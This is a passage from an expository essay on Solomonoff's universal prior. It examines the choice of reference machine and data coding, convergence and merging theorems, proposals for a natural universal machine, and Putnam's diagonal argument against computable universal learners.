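The construction works for any finite data x and any finite continuation y. Let ν be the hypothesis "x, then y, then zeros forever" and give it a weight of 0.99. The mixture then assigns xy a probability of at least 0.99. Since the probability of x is at most 1, the probability of y given x is also at least 0.99. So whatever the data, any finite continuation is highly probable under some universal prior, and increasing the weight of ν brings that probability arbitrarily close to 1.

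A prior can also make the same wrong prediction many times. Suppose that it gives weight 0.999 to "one zero, then ones", a thousandth of that to "two zeros, then ones", and so on up to a hundred zeros, dividing the weight by 1,000 each time. The remaining 10^(−300) goes to ξ. By the lemma, this prior is a universal mixture. If the sequence is all zeros, then after each of the first hundred zeros the prior assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to the next symbol being a one. Its total loss on this sequence exceeds that of ξ by nearly 1,000 bits. On any machine that produces this prior, the shortest program for endless zeros has at least 997 bits.

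The number of mistakes a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of the sequence's shortest program on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that if this program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors.

These priors are contrived, and nobody would adopt one by accident, but it is hard to say what is wrong with them. The data up to the break cannot show it, because ν predicted those data perfectly. Defenders of the universal prior reply that different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates, or that only natural machines should count. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* observes that the first reply, even if correct, gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after any finite number of emeralds.

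### Coding the world into bits

Even with the machine fixed, the predictions about emeralds depend on how the observer encodes emeralds as bits. Suppose one observer writes 0 for green and 1 for blue, and another writes 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. After ten green emeralds, both have written 0000000000. If both use the first toy machine, both give another 0 a probability of about 0.9999. The first observer therefore predicts that the next emerald will almost certainly be green, and the second predicts that it will almost certainly be blue.

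The second observer could have reached the same prediction with the first observer's code and a different machine. Let U′ be a machine that runs U and reverses every output bit after the tenth. U′ is universal if U is, and it gives each record in the green code the same probability that U gives the matching record in the grue code. So changing the code is equivalent to changing the machine whenever a program can translate between the two codes bit by bit in both directions. If that program is short, the two observers' total losses on a given series of emeralds cannot differ by much.

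Changing the machine cannot compensate for every difference between codes. If an observer records only whether each emerald is heavy or light, the data contain no information about colour, whichever machine is used. Practical problems involve many such coding decisions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* mentions that the state of the stock market could be written as a binary sequence in many ways, but sets the issue aside because it takes the choice of machine to be a more direct source of the same worry. That seems too quick if the hope is to find one natural machine, because even a perfectly natural machine gives definite predictions about emeralds only together with a code.

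### Titelbaum's theorem

Goodman examined only a handful of theories of confirmation, so a better theory might have escaped his objection. Titelbaum proves a general result about any relation in which evidence e favours one hypothesis, h₁, over another, h₂. He assumes that if e favours h₁ over h₂, it does not favour h₂ over h₁. Favouring need not come in degrees, and some pairs of hypotheses may not be comparable, so the result covers far weaker notions than numerical probability.

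Two further conditions seem reasonable for an objective relation of this kind:

- It is substantive. In at least one case e favours h₁ over h₂ although the three statements are logically independent, which means that any combination of them could be true or false together.
- It treats predicates alike. If exchanging predicates turns h₁ into h₂ and h₂ into h₁ while e keeps its meaning, then e favours neither. For instance, exchanging F and G turns "a is F or H" into "a is G or H" but does not affect the evidence "a is H or I".

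The theorem is that no relation satisfies both conditions. The proof starts from any three independent statements and takes two steps to describe the same possibilities in a new vocabulary.

The first step is to equalize the number of state descriptions that make only h₁ true and the number that make only h₂ true. Suppose one makes only h₁ true and three make only h₂ true. One can split the single h₁ state into three by adding predicates for unrelated properties, such as whether an object's mass in grams has a 3 in its first decimal place. The same method equalizes the number of states in which e is true with only h₁ and the number in which e is true with only h₂.

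The second step pairs every state that favours only h₁ in this sense with one that favours only h₂ and has the same truth value for e. It adds two predicates, F* and G*. The h₁ state is G* but not F*, its partner is F* but not G*, and they agree on every other predicate. Exchanging F* and G* now exchanges h₁ with h₂ and leaves e unchanged, so by the second condition e favours neither hypothesis. The new vocabulary changed only how the propositions are described, so e favoured neither hypothesis in the old vocabulary either.

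F* and G* are as artificial as "grue", and a critic may refuse to count them as real properties. But then the critic's relation fails the second condition because, as Titelbaum argues, it gives some properties special treatment before any evidence comes in. Evidence rules out possible worlds but doesn't rank the ones that remain.

We also can't learn from the evidence which properties deserve this treatment. A chemist in the late eighteenth century who wondered whether "phlogiston" or "oxygen" named a real kind of thing had to ask which theory the experiments supported. If he must already know the real kinds to answer that, he can't use the experiments to discover them. Titelbaum admits that he cannot rule out our knowing the special properties through pure reason, but he thinks this would take implausibly strong powers of reasoning. He prefers to say that how strongly evidence supports one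 hypothesis over another also depends on something else, such as a person's prior or native language.

The theorem covers only simple languages that name finitely many objects and ascribe properties to them, without words such as "all" and "some". Titelbaum regards this limit as the best objection to the theorem. The universal prior still falls under it, because such a language can describe finite strings. Each position in the string gets a name, and a single predicate records whether its bit is 1. For a given machine and code, the universal prior favours some continuations over others, although all of them are logically independent of the data. It must therefore treat some properties as special, and the machine and the code determine which. The theorem shows that no cleverer definition could remove this dependence and still let evidence support predictions in the way Keynes wanted, unless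 pure reason can identify the special properties, though it does not show that the prior is a bad one.

### The comparison with Carnap

In both systems, the same observations of emeralds can support opposite predictions. With one predicate, F, every method in Carnap's continuum gives the next individual a probability of at least 1/2 of being F after ten F's out of ten, so predicting against the run requires changing the predicates. Solomonoff's class includes priors that assign odds of 999 to 1 against another F while the symbols keep their meaning. For a fixed way of recording the evidence, universal priors therefore disagree more widely than Carnap's methods do.

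The order reverses when the methods are compared by the loss a bad choice causes. Suppose all emeralds are green, and a Carnapian uses c* with "grue", where t falls after the tenth emerald. She records ten grue emeralds and then only bleen ones. She gives even odds that the next emerald is bleen only after seeing ten bleen ones. After a thousand bleen emeralds, her total loss exceeds that of a Carnapian who uses "green" by about 78 bits, and the gap grows without limit. The observer with the universal prior 0.99ν + 0.01ξ never falls more than 6.6 bits behind ξ, however long the record becomes.

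Solomonoff's theory therefore keeps the dependence on language that he disliked in Carnap's, but for any two machines, the invariance theorem limits the extra loss from using one instead of the other. No single limit covers all machines. A prior that gave a high probability to the run ending after each of the first thousand zeros could lose nearly 10,000 bits.

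## Whether different universal priors come to agree

An odd reference machine would matter less if its effect on predictions were temporary. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the argument that shared evidence eventually removes this effect the "convergence reply". The argument rests on several theorems of different strength, all of which rely on dominance.

### Bounds on error

Suppose a K-bit program on the reference machine outputs an endless sequence. By the earlier dominance argument, the prior's total log loss on the sequence never exceeds K bits. An observer who always guesses the more probable bit is wrong only when the bit that occurs had a probability of at most 1/2, and each such error adds at least one bit of log loss. She therefore makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. If K is 100 and she switches to a machine that needs a 500-bit prefix to simulate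 the first one, the limit rises to 600.

If the source is random, nobody can guess every bit, and the aim is to match the source's probabilities. Let μ be the computable measure that generates the data, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

Σ E[(M(0 | x) − μ(0 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

up to a constant that depends on the machine. The sum runs over all steps, x stands for the data before each step, and E is the average over the data that μ might produce. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give the limit as ½ ln(1/w), where w is the fraction of μ's probability that M is sure to give every string. For a universal prior, w is about 2^(−K(μ)).

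The proof compares the expected log losses of M and μ. If μ gives the next bit a probability a of being 0 and M gives it b, then M's expected loss at that step exceeds μ's by at least 2(a − b)²/ln 2 bits. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the extra loss is 0.0294 bits and the lower bound is 0.0289. By dominance, the extra losses add up to at most about K(μ) bits, so the squared errors add up to at most about K(μ)(ln 2)/2, which is Solomonoff's limit.

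When K(μ) = 100, the limit on the total squared prediction error is about 35. Switching to a reference machine that adds 500 bits to K(μ) raises the limit to about 208. Dividing the limit by the number of observations and taking the square root gives a limit on the typical error of a prediction.

| Observations | Typical error at most, K(μ) = 100 | Typical error at most, K(μ) = 600 |
|---|---|---|
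| 100 | 0.59 | no limit |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

Someone who always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so after a hundred observations the theorem's bound is not useful on either machine. After a million, the choice of machine makes little difference to the average.

These limits apply to averages over possible data, so an unlucky observer might do worse, though Hutter and Muchnik show that doing much worse is unlikely. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For K(μ) = 100, the expected total distance is at most about 69, and the chance that the total exceeds 90 is less than 1 in 30,000.

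### Merging of opinions

A finite total of squared errors implies that M's probability for the next bit converges to μ's, with μ-probability 1. But two observers can come to agree about each next bit and still disagree about the more distant future. For example, if every individual observed so far is F, Carnap's c* assigns a probability approaching 1 to the next one being F, in agreement with the hypothesis that everything is F, but the probability it assigns to that hypothesis stays at zero.

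In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a condition under which such gaps close. Let p and p′ be two probability measures such that every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under p′. Then, with p-probability 1, the largest difference, over all events, between their probabilities given the shared data tends to zero as the data grow. The events may concern the whole infinite future, such as "no white raven ever appears". The pair in the example above fails the condition, because the law has probability 1 under the hypothesis and 0 under c*.

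Every universal prior meets the condition for every computable source μ, because it gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Its forecasts about the whole future therefore converge to those of μ with μ-probability 1. Since there are only countably many universal machines, the exceptional outcomes for all of them combined have μ-probability zero, so all universal priors come to agree with μ and with one another. This is the most secure form of the convergence reply, and it still holds after normalisation, which never lowers the probability of a string. It applies only to observers who do not act, since an agent gets no comparable guarantee about actions it never takes.

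Agreement here means that the differences between probabilities tend to zero, but there can still be large disagreements about the odds of rare events. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, the source produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³) as long as only zeros have appeared, so it has a 45% chance of never producing a 1. If the zeros continue forever, M's probability for a 1 also tends to zero, but it exceeds the true probability by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. An insurer who set premiums by M's probabilities would overcharge by that growing factor.

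*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues for a stronger form of agreement that does not refer to a true source. It claims that, for any two normalised universal priors, each gives probability 1 to their merging. The paper's reason is that the unnormalised priors dominate each other, so any event with positive probability under one normalised prior also has positive probability under the other.

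This step does not hold for semimeasures in general. Let A give each one-bit extension of a string a quarter of that string's probability, so that A loses half its probability with each bit. Let B equal A, except that it doubles the value of every string of odd length that ends in 1. B is still a semimeasure, and it never differs from A by more than a factor of two, so each dominates the other. Normalising A produces a fair coin. Normalising B produces a coin that lands 1 with probability 2/3 on every odd-numbered toss, so the two sets of predictions never converge.

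Neither A nor B is universal, so normalised universal priors may still merge. Proving that they do would require a result about how fast universal priors lose probability, which dominance alone doesn't determine.

The stronger claim holds without normalisation. After a prefix of c bits, U behaves exactly as V would, including stopping where V stops. So every event about the output, including its ending after ten given bits, is at least 2^(−c) times as probable under U as under V. If one treats both priors as probability measures over finite and infinite sequences, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies in both directions. This requires treating the missing probability as a real chance that the data end, and Sterkenburg finds merging harder to interpret for semimeasures.

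In a fixed language, any two of Carnap's methods with λ strictly between zero and infinity also merge, and subjective Bayesians have long used such theorems to explain how scientists with different priors can end up agreeing. Universal priors are special because they merge on every computable source. If long-run agreement is the only objectivity available, Solomonoff's theory has the same kind that subjective Bayesians claim, extended to this wider range of sources.

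The source might not be computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. The bound on log loss needs no assumption about the source, and Sterkenburg compares it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that induction cannot be shown always to succeed, but that it succeeds wherever any method does. Similarly, the universal prior has a low total loss whenever some computable predictor has one. However, two universal priors can have close losses on a sequence even if their predictions for it never come to agree.

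### Random sequences without agreement

A result that holds with probability 1 can still fail for some sequences, and it was natural to hope that all of these would be atypical of the source. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a typical, or random, sequence. In Levin's version, a sequence is random for μ if the probability M assigns to its initial segments never exceeds some fixed multiple of the probability μ assigns to them. Such a sequence passes every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers, and μ produces one with probability 1.

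Earlier publications claimed that every universal prior converges to μ on all these sequences, but the proof contained an error. Hutter and Muchnik then constructed a counterexample for the fair coin.

1. They take a universal prior M and write a sequence α bit by bit. The nth bit is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. The two continuations share the probability of the string before them, so if one of them is above 2^(−n), the other must be below it. M therefore never gives α more probability than a fair coin does, which makes α random.

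2. They read infinite sequences as binary fractions between 0 and 1, and define a semimeasure ν that spreads weight evenly over the fractions below α and puts none above it. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, α lies in the lower half of the remaining interval. The upper half is then entirely above α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty. As a program improves its estimates of M from below, its estimates of α only rise, which makes ν lower semicomputable.

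3. They mix the two, with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M. By the mixing lemma, the result is a universal prior. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, this prior gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. That happens at about a quarter of all positions, so the predictions never settle at 1/2.

Sterkenburg built on this work to show that any two universal priors have sequences on which their predictions never converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* treats these exceptions as a normal feature of Bayesian convergence theorems. That is reasonable to a point, since α is uncomputable and a fair coin has probability zero of producing it. But the exceptions mean that two observers could share an endless record that passes every effective test of fairness and still disagree.

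Hutter and Muchnik also found a predictor that converges on every random sequence of every computable source. It mixes only semimeasures that are nearly measures, and it is not universal. They left open whether some universal prior has the same property, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* still listed the question as open in 2009. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proofs that use only dominance cannot settle the question. If some universal priors did converge on all these sequences, that would be a mathematical reason to prefer their reference machines.

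### The next emerald

None of these theorems determines when the errors will occur. The last section described a universal prior that gives a high probability to a blue emerald after ten green ones. That prior satisfies every bound given here, and if all emeralds are green, its predictions merge with those of more ordinary universal priors from the eleventh emerald onwards. For any number of green emeralds, some universal prior still gives a high probability to the next one being blue, so no amount of evidence is enough to make all universal priors agree.

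*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* makes this objection and cites the philosopher Adam Elga (2016), who holds that long-run convergence does not address worries about subjectivity in the short run. It then grants, for the sake of argument, that convergence provides some objectivity, because its main target is computable approximations, which need not converge even in the long run. This concedes a lot, since someone predicting the next emerald has only a finite record to go on.

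A defender can answer that the machine should be fixed before the emeralds arrive, which limits the damage. Suppose that "green for ever" has a 20-bit program on an ordinary machine U, and that V imitates U after a 500-bit prefix. V's total loss on an endless run of green emeralds is then at most 520 bits. V loses about 10 bits each time it gives blue a probability of 99.9% and the emerald is green, so this can happen at most 52 times. Over a million green emeralds, a randomly chosen prediction has at most about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being one of these errors.

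But the observer wants to know about the present moment, which she did not pick at random, and she cannot tell from the bound whether it is one of the 52. She can assume that the present is typical, which would apply the principle of indifference to moments in time. Goodman's grue was designed to challenge this assumption, since it singles out the present as the moment when the colours change.

### Conditioning on what is already known

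Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for a short record x and any finite continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation. They reply that real observers never start from a short record. An observer who wants to predict what follows x should put all her prior knowledge y in front of it and predict what follows yx. The string y could even represent all scientific knowledge. The combined string is long, so the choice of machine should have little effect on the prediction.

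The reply is strongest where the background contains the pattern to be learned. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a series of identical copies of an image that takes about a million bits to describe. Before the first copy arrives, the bound on total errors is roughly a million. Afterwards, a short program can copy the earlier data, and a bound they report on future errors falls to a small number. An observer who already knows how thousands of other minerals behave is in a similar position when she meets her first emerald, because it takes few extra bits to specify that this mineral keeps its colour too.

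It takes few extra bits, at least on most machines. The reply still lets someone choose a strange machine, because yx is a finite string. A universal prior can put nearly all its weight on the hypothesis "everything in y, then ten green emeralds, then blue ones", which fits all of science to date.

Fixing both machines before y arrives rules out that manoeuvre when y is long enough, but the worst case does not improve as y grows. Suppose that each of two machines can imitate the other after a 500-bit prefix. Their total losses then differ by at most 500 bits, whatever the data. If V is 500 bits ahead when the background record ends, it can lose 1,000 bits more than U on the data that follow. If the source is computable, such a reversal becomes less likely as the record grows, and the two sets of predictions merge with probability 1. How long the record must be depends on the source, which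 the observer does not know.

If y contains only raw observations, nobody has ever written it down, and its effect on any actual prediction is a guess. If it also includes accepted theories, as the phrase "scientific knowledge" suggests, somebody has already judged which theories the observations support, and the prior was supposed to supply that judgement. A working forecaster can accept this, since she has to start from current science anyway. Keynes would have approved of using all the evidence, but he also thought that ten green emeralds, taken by themselves, support a prediction to a definite degree, and the reply does not determine that degree.

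## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

The bounds in the last section help someone who chooses a reference machine before the evidence arrives, but they do not determine which machine to choose. Several researchers have looked for a rule that selects one, or at least excludes the contrived ones. Others have concluded that no such rule exists and have tried to work without one.

### Short compilers

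Hutter requires that any machine in a natural group of universal machines be able to simulate any other after a short prefix. A machine with a built-in encyclopedia does not belong in a group with ordinary machines, because they could simulate it only after a prefix containing almost the whole encyclopedia.

However, the condition only compares machines with one another, so it cannot be used to choose between two groups that both meet it. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and keep the results as a key. We then modify every machine in a natural group so that it reverses its nth output bit whenever the nth toss came up heads. Any prefix that made U imitate V before the change also makes the modified U imitate the modified V, so compilers within the new group are exactly as short as in the old one. Compilers between the groups are about a million bits long in both directions, because they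 must contain the key. We can call the modified machines unnatural only if we measure from a machine in the original group, which assumes the choice of machine we were trying to justify.

Two machines in the same group can also make opposite predictions. An ordinary machine needs only a short prefix to imitate one that reverses every output bit after the tenth. If the ordinary machine counts as natural, so does the reversing one, even though after ten green emeralds its prior predicts that the next will be blue. The condition keeps the total losses of the group's members close together, but this produces agreement only among people who already share a standard of naturalness.

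### Machines that imitate one another at random

The compiler one machine needs to imitate another often differs in length from the compiler needed for the reverse. The encyclopedia machine, for example, needs only one bit to imitate an ordinary machine. In his 2010 paper *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to use this difference to measure how natural a machine is without first choosing a reference machine.

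After a universal machine reads one bit of input, it processes the rest as some other machine would, so each bit leads from one machine to another. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is still universal. Müller considers a random walk that moves between universal machines in this way. If both bits lead to universal machines, the walk follows either with equal probability, and otherwise it follows the one that does. If U can imitate V after a prefix of c bits, a walk from U is at V after c steps with probability at least 2^(−c).

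A stationary distribution assigns each machine a probability that another step of the walk leaves unchanged. Suppose there were only two machines, and that at each step the walk moved from the ordinary one to the contrived one with probability 1/1,000 and back with probability 1/2. The stationary distribution would give the ordinary machine probability 500/501 and the contrived one 1/501, because moves in the two directions would then be equally likely. In the long run the walk would spend 99.8% of its time at the ordinary machine, wherever it started. Müller hoped to find such probabilities for all universal machines and use them to weight an average of the machines' priors.

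He proved that there are none. His proof uses a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mₙ reads the next n bits of input. If they are all zeros, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine U from then on. Otherwise, it behaves like the next machine in the series. Every Mₙ is universal, because n zeros are enough to make it imitate U.

| Machine | Chance of moving to U | Chance that the walk has not yet moved to U |
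|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| M₂ | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| M₃ | 1/8 | 0.328 |
| M₄ | 1/16 | 0.308 |
| M₅ | 1/32 | 0.298 |

The last column falls towards 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has about a 29% chance of following the series forever. Every universal machine can imitate M₁ after some finite prefix, so a walk that kept returning to its starting point would eventually reach M₁ and follow the series forever. The walk therefore visits each machine only finitely often. Its long-run share of time at each machine is zero, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, because each machine in the series mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

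Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set returns to one home machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. If that string has eight bits, the home machine's probability is at least 1/256. But the probabilities depend on the choice of string and home machine.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof shows more clearly why the approach fails. A renaming is a computable rule that exchanges output strings one for one, such as flipping every bit after the tenth. If we apply the same renaming to every machine's output, each prefix by which one machine simulates another still works. A stationary distribution over all universal machines would therefore have to give a string the same probability as each of its renamed versions. Every string has infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal probabilities would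 add up to more than 1 unless they were all zero.

Müller connects renaming with the way people describe physical objects. A physicist who records the state of a gas as a string of bits may list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and switching between the two formats renames the states. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail.

His proofs support the narrower claim that no criterion based only on how machines imitate one another can distinguish a machine from its renamed versions. A criterion might also consider how much material is needed to build a machine, for example, but its defender would then have to explain why that amount should affect how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One can respond to Titelbaum's theorem about predicates in the same way, by treating some properties as special before any evidence comes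 in.

### The universe as the machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, takes the universe itself as the reference machine and defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that emits it. A machine of volume V receives a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV), where λ determines how fast the weight falls with volume. The probability of a message is the total weight of the machines whose output begins with it, divided by the total weight of the machines that emit anything.

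This replaces the choice of a programming language with the choice of λ. If one machine takes up 10 units of volume and another 20, the odds favour the smaller one by about 22,000 to 1 for λ = 1, but only 2.7 to 1 for λ = 0.1. Özkural regards 1 as the unbiased value, though he allows that there may be physical reasons for a smaller one. He prefers Planck units, the natural units of fundamental physics. A cubic micrometre contains about 2 × 10^86 Planck volumes. With λ = 1, a machine 1% larger than that would have so much less weight that it would take more than 10^84 bits of evidence to make up the difference.

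Özkural also proposes six alternatives to volume. They measure energy, or energy multiplied by time, and some include what it takes to build the machine. He does not show that these measures agree, and a small, slow machine may be simpler than a large, fast one on one measure but more complex on another. The symbols can still be renamed. He imagines a machine that emits photons, with a different frequency for each symbol, and someone has to decide which frequency stands for which symbol.

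He acknowledges two drawbacks. Physicists do not yet have a complete description of the universe at its lowest level. Also, a reasoner starting from that level could not feasibly solve everyday problems without prior information, which he would store in an attached memory bank.

Even a standard based on a complete physics would lack the objectivity that Keynes wanted. Everyone in our universe would share it, but it would rest on a fact about nature, as Keynes's principle of limited variety does. People also discovered the laws of physics by induction, so a reasoner would need some way to weigh evidence before she could adopt the standard.

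### Averages over all machines

If no single machine stands out, one might average the universal priors of all of them. Young proved that weighted averages of all universal priors form the same class as the universal priors. The harder half of the proof shows how to turn a choice of machine into a choice of weights.

Let ξ be any universal prior, for instance the one that expects a blue emerald after ten green ones. Let A be any average that gives every universal prior a positive weight. A is lower semicomputable, so it appears somewhere in ξ's own list of hypotheses with a positive weight. Young removes a part δ of that weight, small enough to leave some behind, and scales up all the weights that remain. The result is another universal prior, ξ′, and

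ξ = (1 − δ) × ξ′ + δ × A.

Since A already includes every universal prior, ξ′ among them, the right-hand side is also an average of all universal priors. If δ is 0.01, this average gives ξ′ more than 99% of the weight. The prior that predicts a blue emerald is therefore an average over all universal machines, so averaging has not excluded any prior. Equal weights would avoid favouring one prior, but they are impossible because there are infinitely many machines.

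No program can list all and only the universal machines, but Young shows that including other machines in the average leaves the class of priors unchanged. He acknowledges that his method depends on the weights just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. He also infers that if a special class of natural machines exists, its definition must restrict the weights.

Experience can adjust the weights. After each new, separate sequence, the weight of each machine is multiplied by the probability that its prior gave to that sequence. Suppose two machines have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the second gives each sequence twice the probability that the first does. After ten sequences, the second has about 91% of their combined weight. Young proves that the excess loss per sequence tends to zero as the number of sequences grows, but the starting weights determine how many sequences it takes for the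 excess loss to become small.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that past experience cannot supply the starting weights. They begin with a function that gives each of 19 inputs one of 19 values. After a learner has seen the values for three inputs, 19^16 functions still fit, and for any remaining input exactly 19^15 of them give each possible value. A learner who weights all functions equally therefore learns nothing about the unseen inputs, as with the measure that Carnap rejected. The paper then treats each completed learning problem as a single observation, and the same count applies to the next problem. To learn from past problems which machine works best, a learner must therefore already favour some ways of continuing the series of problems over others.

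### One fixed machine, with knowledge kept separate

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by fixing a single universal machine U and supplying each observer's knowledge on a second input tape, q. This tape contains everything the observer can already access, such as copies of her files and the web. M^q(x) is the probability that U prints an output beginning with x when it runs a random program and can read q. An observer who prefers another machine can put an interpreter for that machine on q, where a short program can find it.

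Program length then measures what Ebtekar and colleagues call accessibility, which they use in place of an absolute notion of simplicity. A program that prints *Hamlet* has to be long on a bare machine, but it can be very short if q contains the play.

Their main theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p. On any data x, and up to a constant that depends only on U, the rival can be ahead in total log loss by at most

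log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)),

where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. If adding p to the observer's tape would raise the probability of x from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−200), the rival can be up to 800 bits ahead. If p contains nothing useful about x, the rival can be ahead only by the constant. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that the observer lacks, as a program with the answers written into it would.

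Some argue that one can choose U so that the constants are small, and that fixing it is not a strong commitment. But small constants do not rule out machines that relabel their output. Modifying U to flip every output bit after the tenth leaves the constant in the theorem unchanged, and with an empty q the modified machine can still make a blue emerald more probable than a green one after ten green ones.

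The layout of q also affects the probabilities. In one code, writing the number 1,000 takes 19 bits and writing a trillion takes 79. Moving a file from address 1,000 to address one trillion would therefore add 60 bits to a program that finds it by address, and cut that program's weight by a factor of about 10^18. A program that searched for the file by its content might avoid some of this added length. Still, two observers with the same knowledge may get different probabilities because they stored it in a different order.

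Of these proposals, this is the closest to Keynes, since it also makes probability relative to what the reasoner knows. For Keynes that knowledge consisted of propositions, but q may also contain software and accepted theories, which reflect earlier judgements about what the evidence supports. The relation between evidence and hypothesis also depends on U and on the layout of q, neither of which is a matter of logic.

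### Knowledge built into the machine

Solomonoff eventually stopped regarding the subjective choice of machine as a defect. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. *Algorithmic Probability*, a later survey of his theory, discusses subjectivity as a feature of the method, alongside completeness and incomputability. On this view, a reasoner should use a machine that reflects what she already knows. A chemist's machine, for example, might have short codes for the elements and common reactions.

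Building knowledge into the reference machine need not lead to different calculations from storing it on a separate tape. As Özkural points out, one can always move the knowledge to a memory bank and let a plain machine read it. Solomonoff's aim is different, since he does not ask two reasoners with different knowledge to start from the same machine.

Whatever a reasoner builds into her reference machine has to come from outside the data she later gives it, or she will count the same evidence twice. Suppose two hypotheses start at even odds, and ten observations favour one of them by 4 to 1. If she builds those 4 to 1 odds into the machine and then feeds it the same ten observations, it will give odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

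This position is close to Ramsey's subjective theory, except that it requires giving some weight to every lower semicomputable hypothesis. Two chemists with different training may still disagree about the next experiment without either having made a mistake.

### Claims that hold on every machine

Another response is to keep only the claims that are true for every universal machine. McQueen and Müller (2026) state this rule in *Realism about the external world*, in a debate about one of Müller's theories. In the theory's simplest version, a person's state at any moment is a string of bits, and the normalised universal prior gives the chance of each possible next bit. Müller regards these as objective chances, private to each person, rather than degrees of belief, but one can apply the rule to degrees of belief too. McQueen and Müller compare the rule to how physicists treat some calculations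 in quantum physics that are reliable only if a certain quantity is small. There is no definition of how small it must be, but physicists know in practice when to trust the result.

On every universal machine, the probability of another one after n ones tends to 1 as n grows. It need not be at least 0.9 after ten ones, however, since any finite continuation of any finite record is highly probable on some universal machine. For a given finite record, the only constraint common to all machines is that the probability of the next bit lies strictly between 0 and 1.

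Müller applies his theory to Boltzmann brains, which are brains assembled by random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Some cosmological models predict far more of these than ordinary brains, which suggests that a person with your memories is probably a Boltzmann brain and is about to see her surroundings dissolve. Müller replies that an ordinary future is much more probable because, given an orderly past, chaotic new data would be harder to compress.

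But a person's present state is a single finite string, and on some universal machines the chaotic future is more probable. McQueen and Müller require the machine to stay fixed as the string grows, which prevents anyone from choosing a different machine to suit each string. Applying the argument to a particular state also requires excluding machines whose compiler constants are large compared with the length of that state. Those constants can be measured only relative to a machine that has already been chosen, and Hutter's condition had the same requirement.

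Anyone can accept the claims that pass the test without choosing a machine, so these claims are as independent of opinion as Keynes could have wished. But they describe only what happens as evidence accumulates without limit. They don't specify how strongly ten green emeralds support the prediction that the eleventh will be green.

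## Why the universal prior cannot be computed

Given a reference machine, the universal prior assigns a definite probability to every continuation of every record. But no program can compute these probabilities for every record, even with unlimited time and memory. The reason is Putnam's 1963 argument, the last of the five objections to Carnap's programme.

### Putnam's two demands

According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took the aim of Carnap's programme to be a "universal learning machine". He made two demands on it:

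1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the machine must eventually give the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, and must continue to do so from then on.
2. The machine's probabilities must be computable.

Putnam made the first demand because he thought scientists' actual methods would eventually detect any computable pattern, so a reconstruction of those methods should too. The second demand follows from the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a rule is not an explicit method if no program can compute its results.

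Putnam's example of a computable pattern was a row of positions in which the prime-numbered ones are red. According to Sterkenburg, Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to cover only "laws of finite span", under which the probability of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He also pointed out that his published methods assumed no order among individuals. Solomonoff could not use either defence, because his data come in a fixed order and his theory is meant to learn every computable pattern.

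### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The two demands conflict. To prove this, suppose that a program computes a predictor's probabilities. We can then build a sequence one bit at a time, using a method logicians call diagonalisation. At each step we compute the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1, and append a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists, because the two probabilities add up to no more than 1. The sequence is computable, since these instructions generate it, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

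After s bits containing s₁ ones, Laplace's rule assigns probability (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2) to the next bit being 1, as does Carnap's c* with one predicate. The table shows the first six steps of the construction against this rule, with 0 chosen in a tie.

| String so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Bit appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
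| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is the alternating sequence. Laplace's rule has a log loss of about 7.1 bits on these six digits and at least one more bit on every digit that follows, while a predictor that assigns probability 1 to alternation has no loss.

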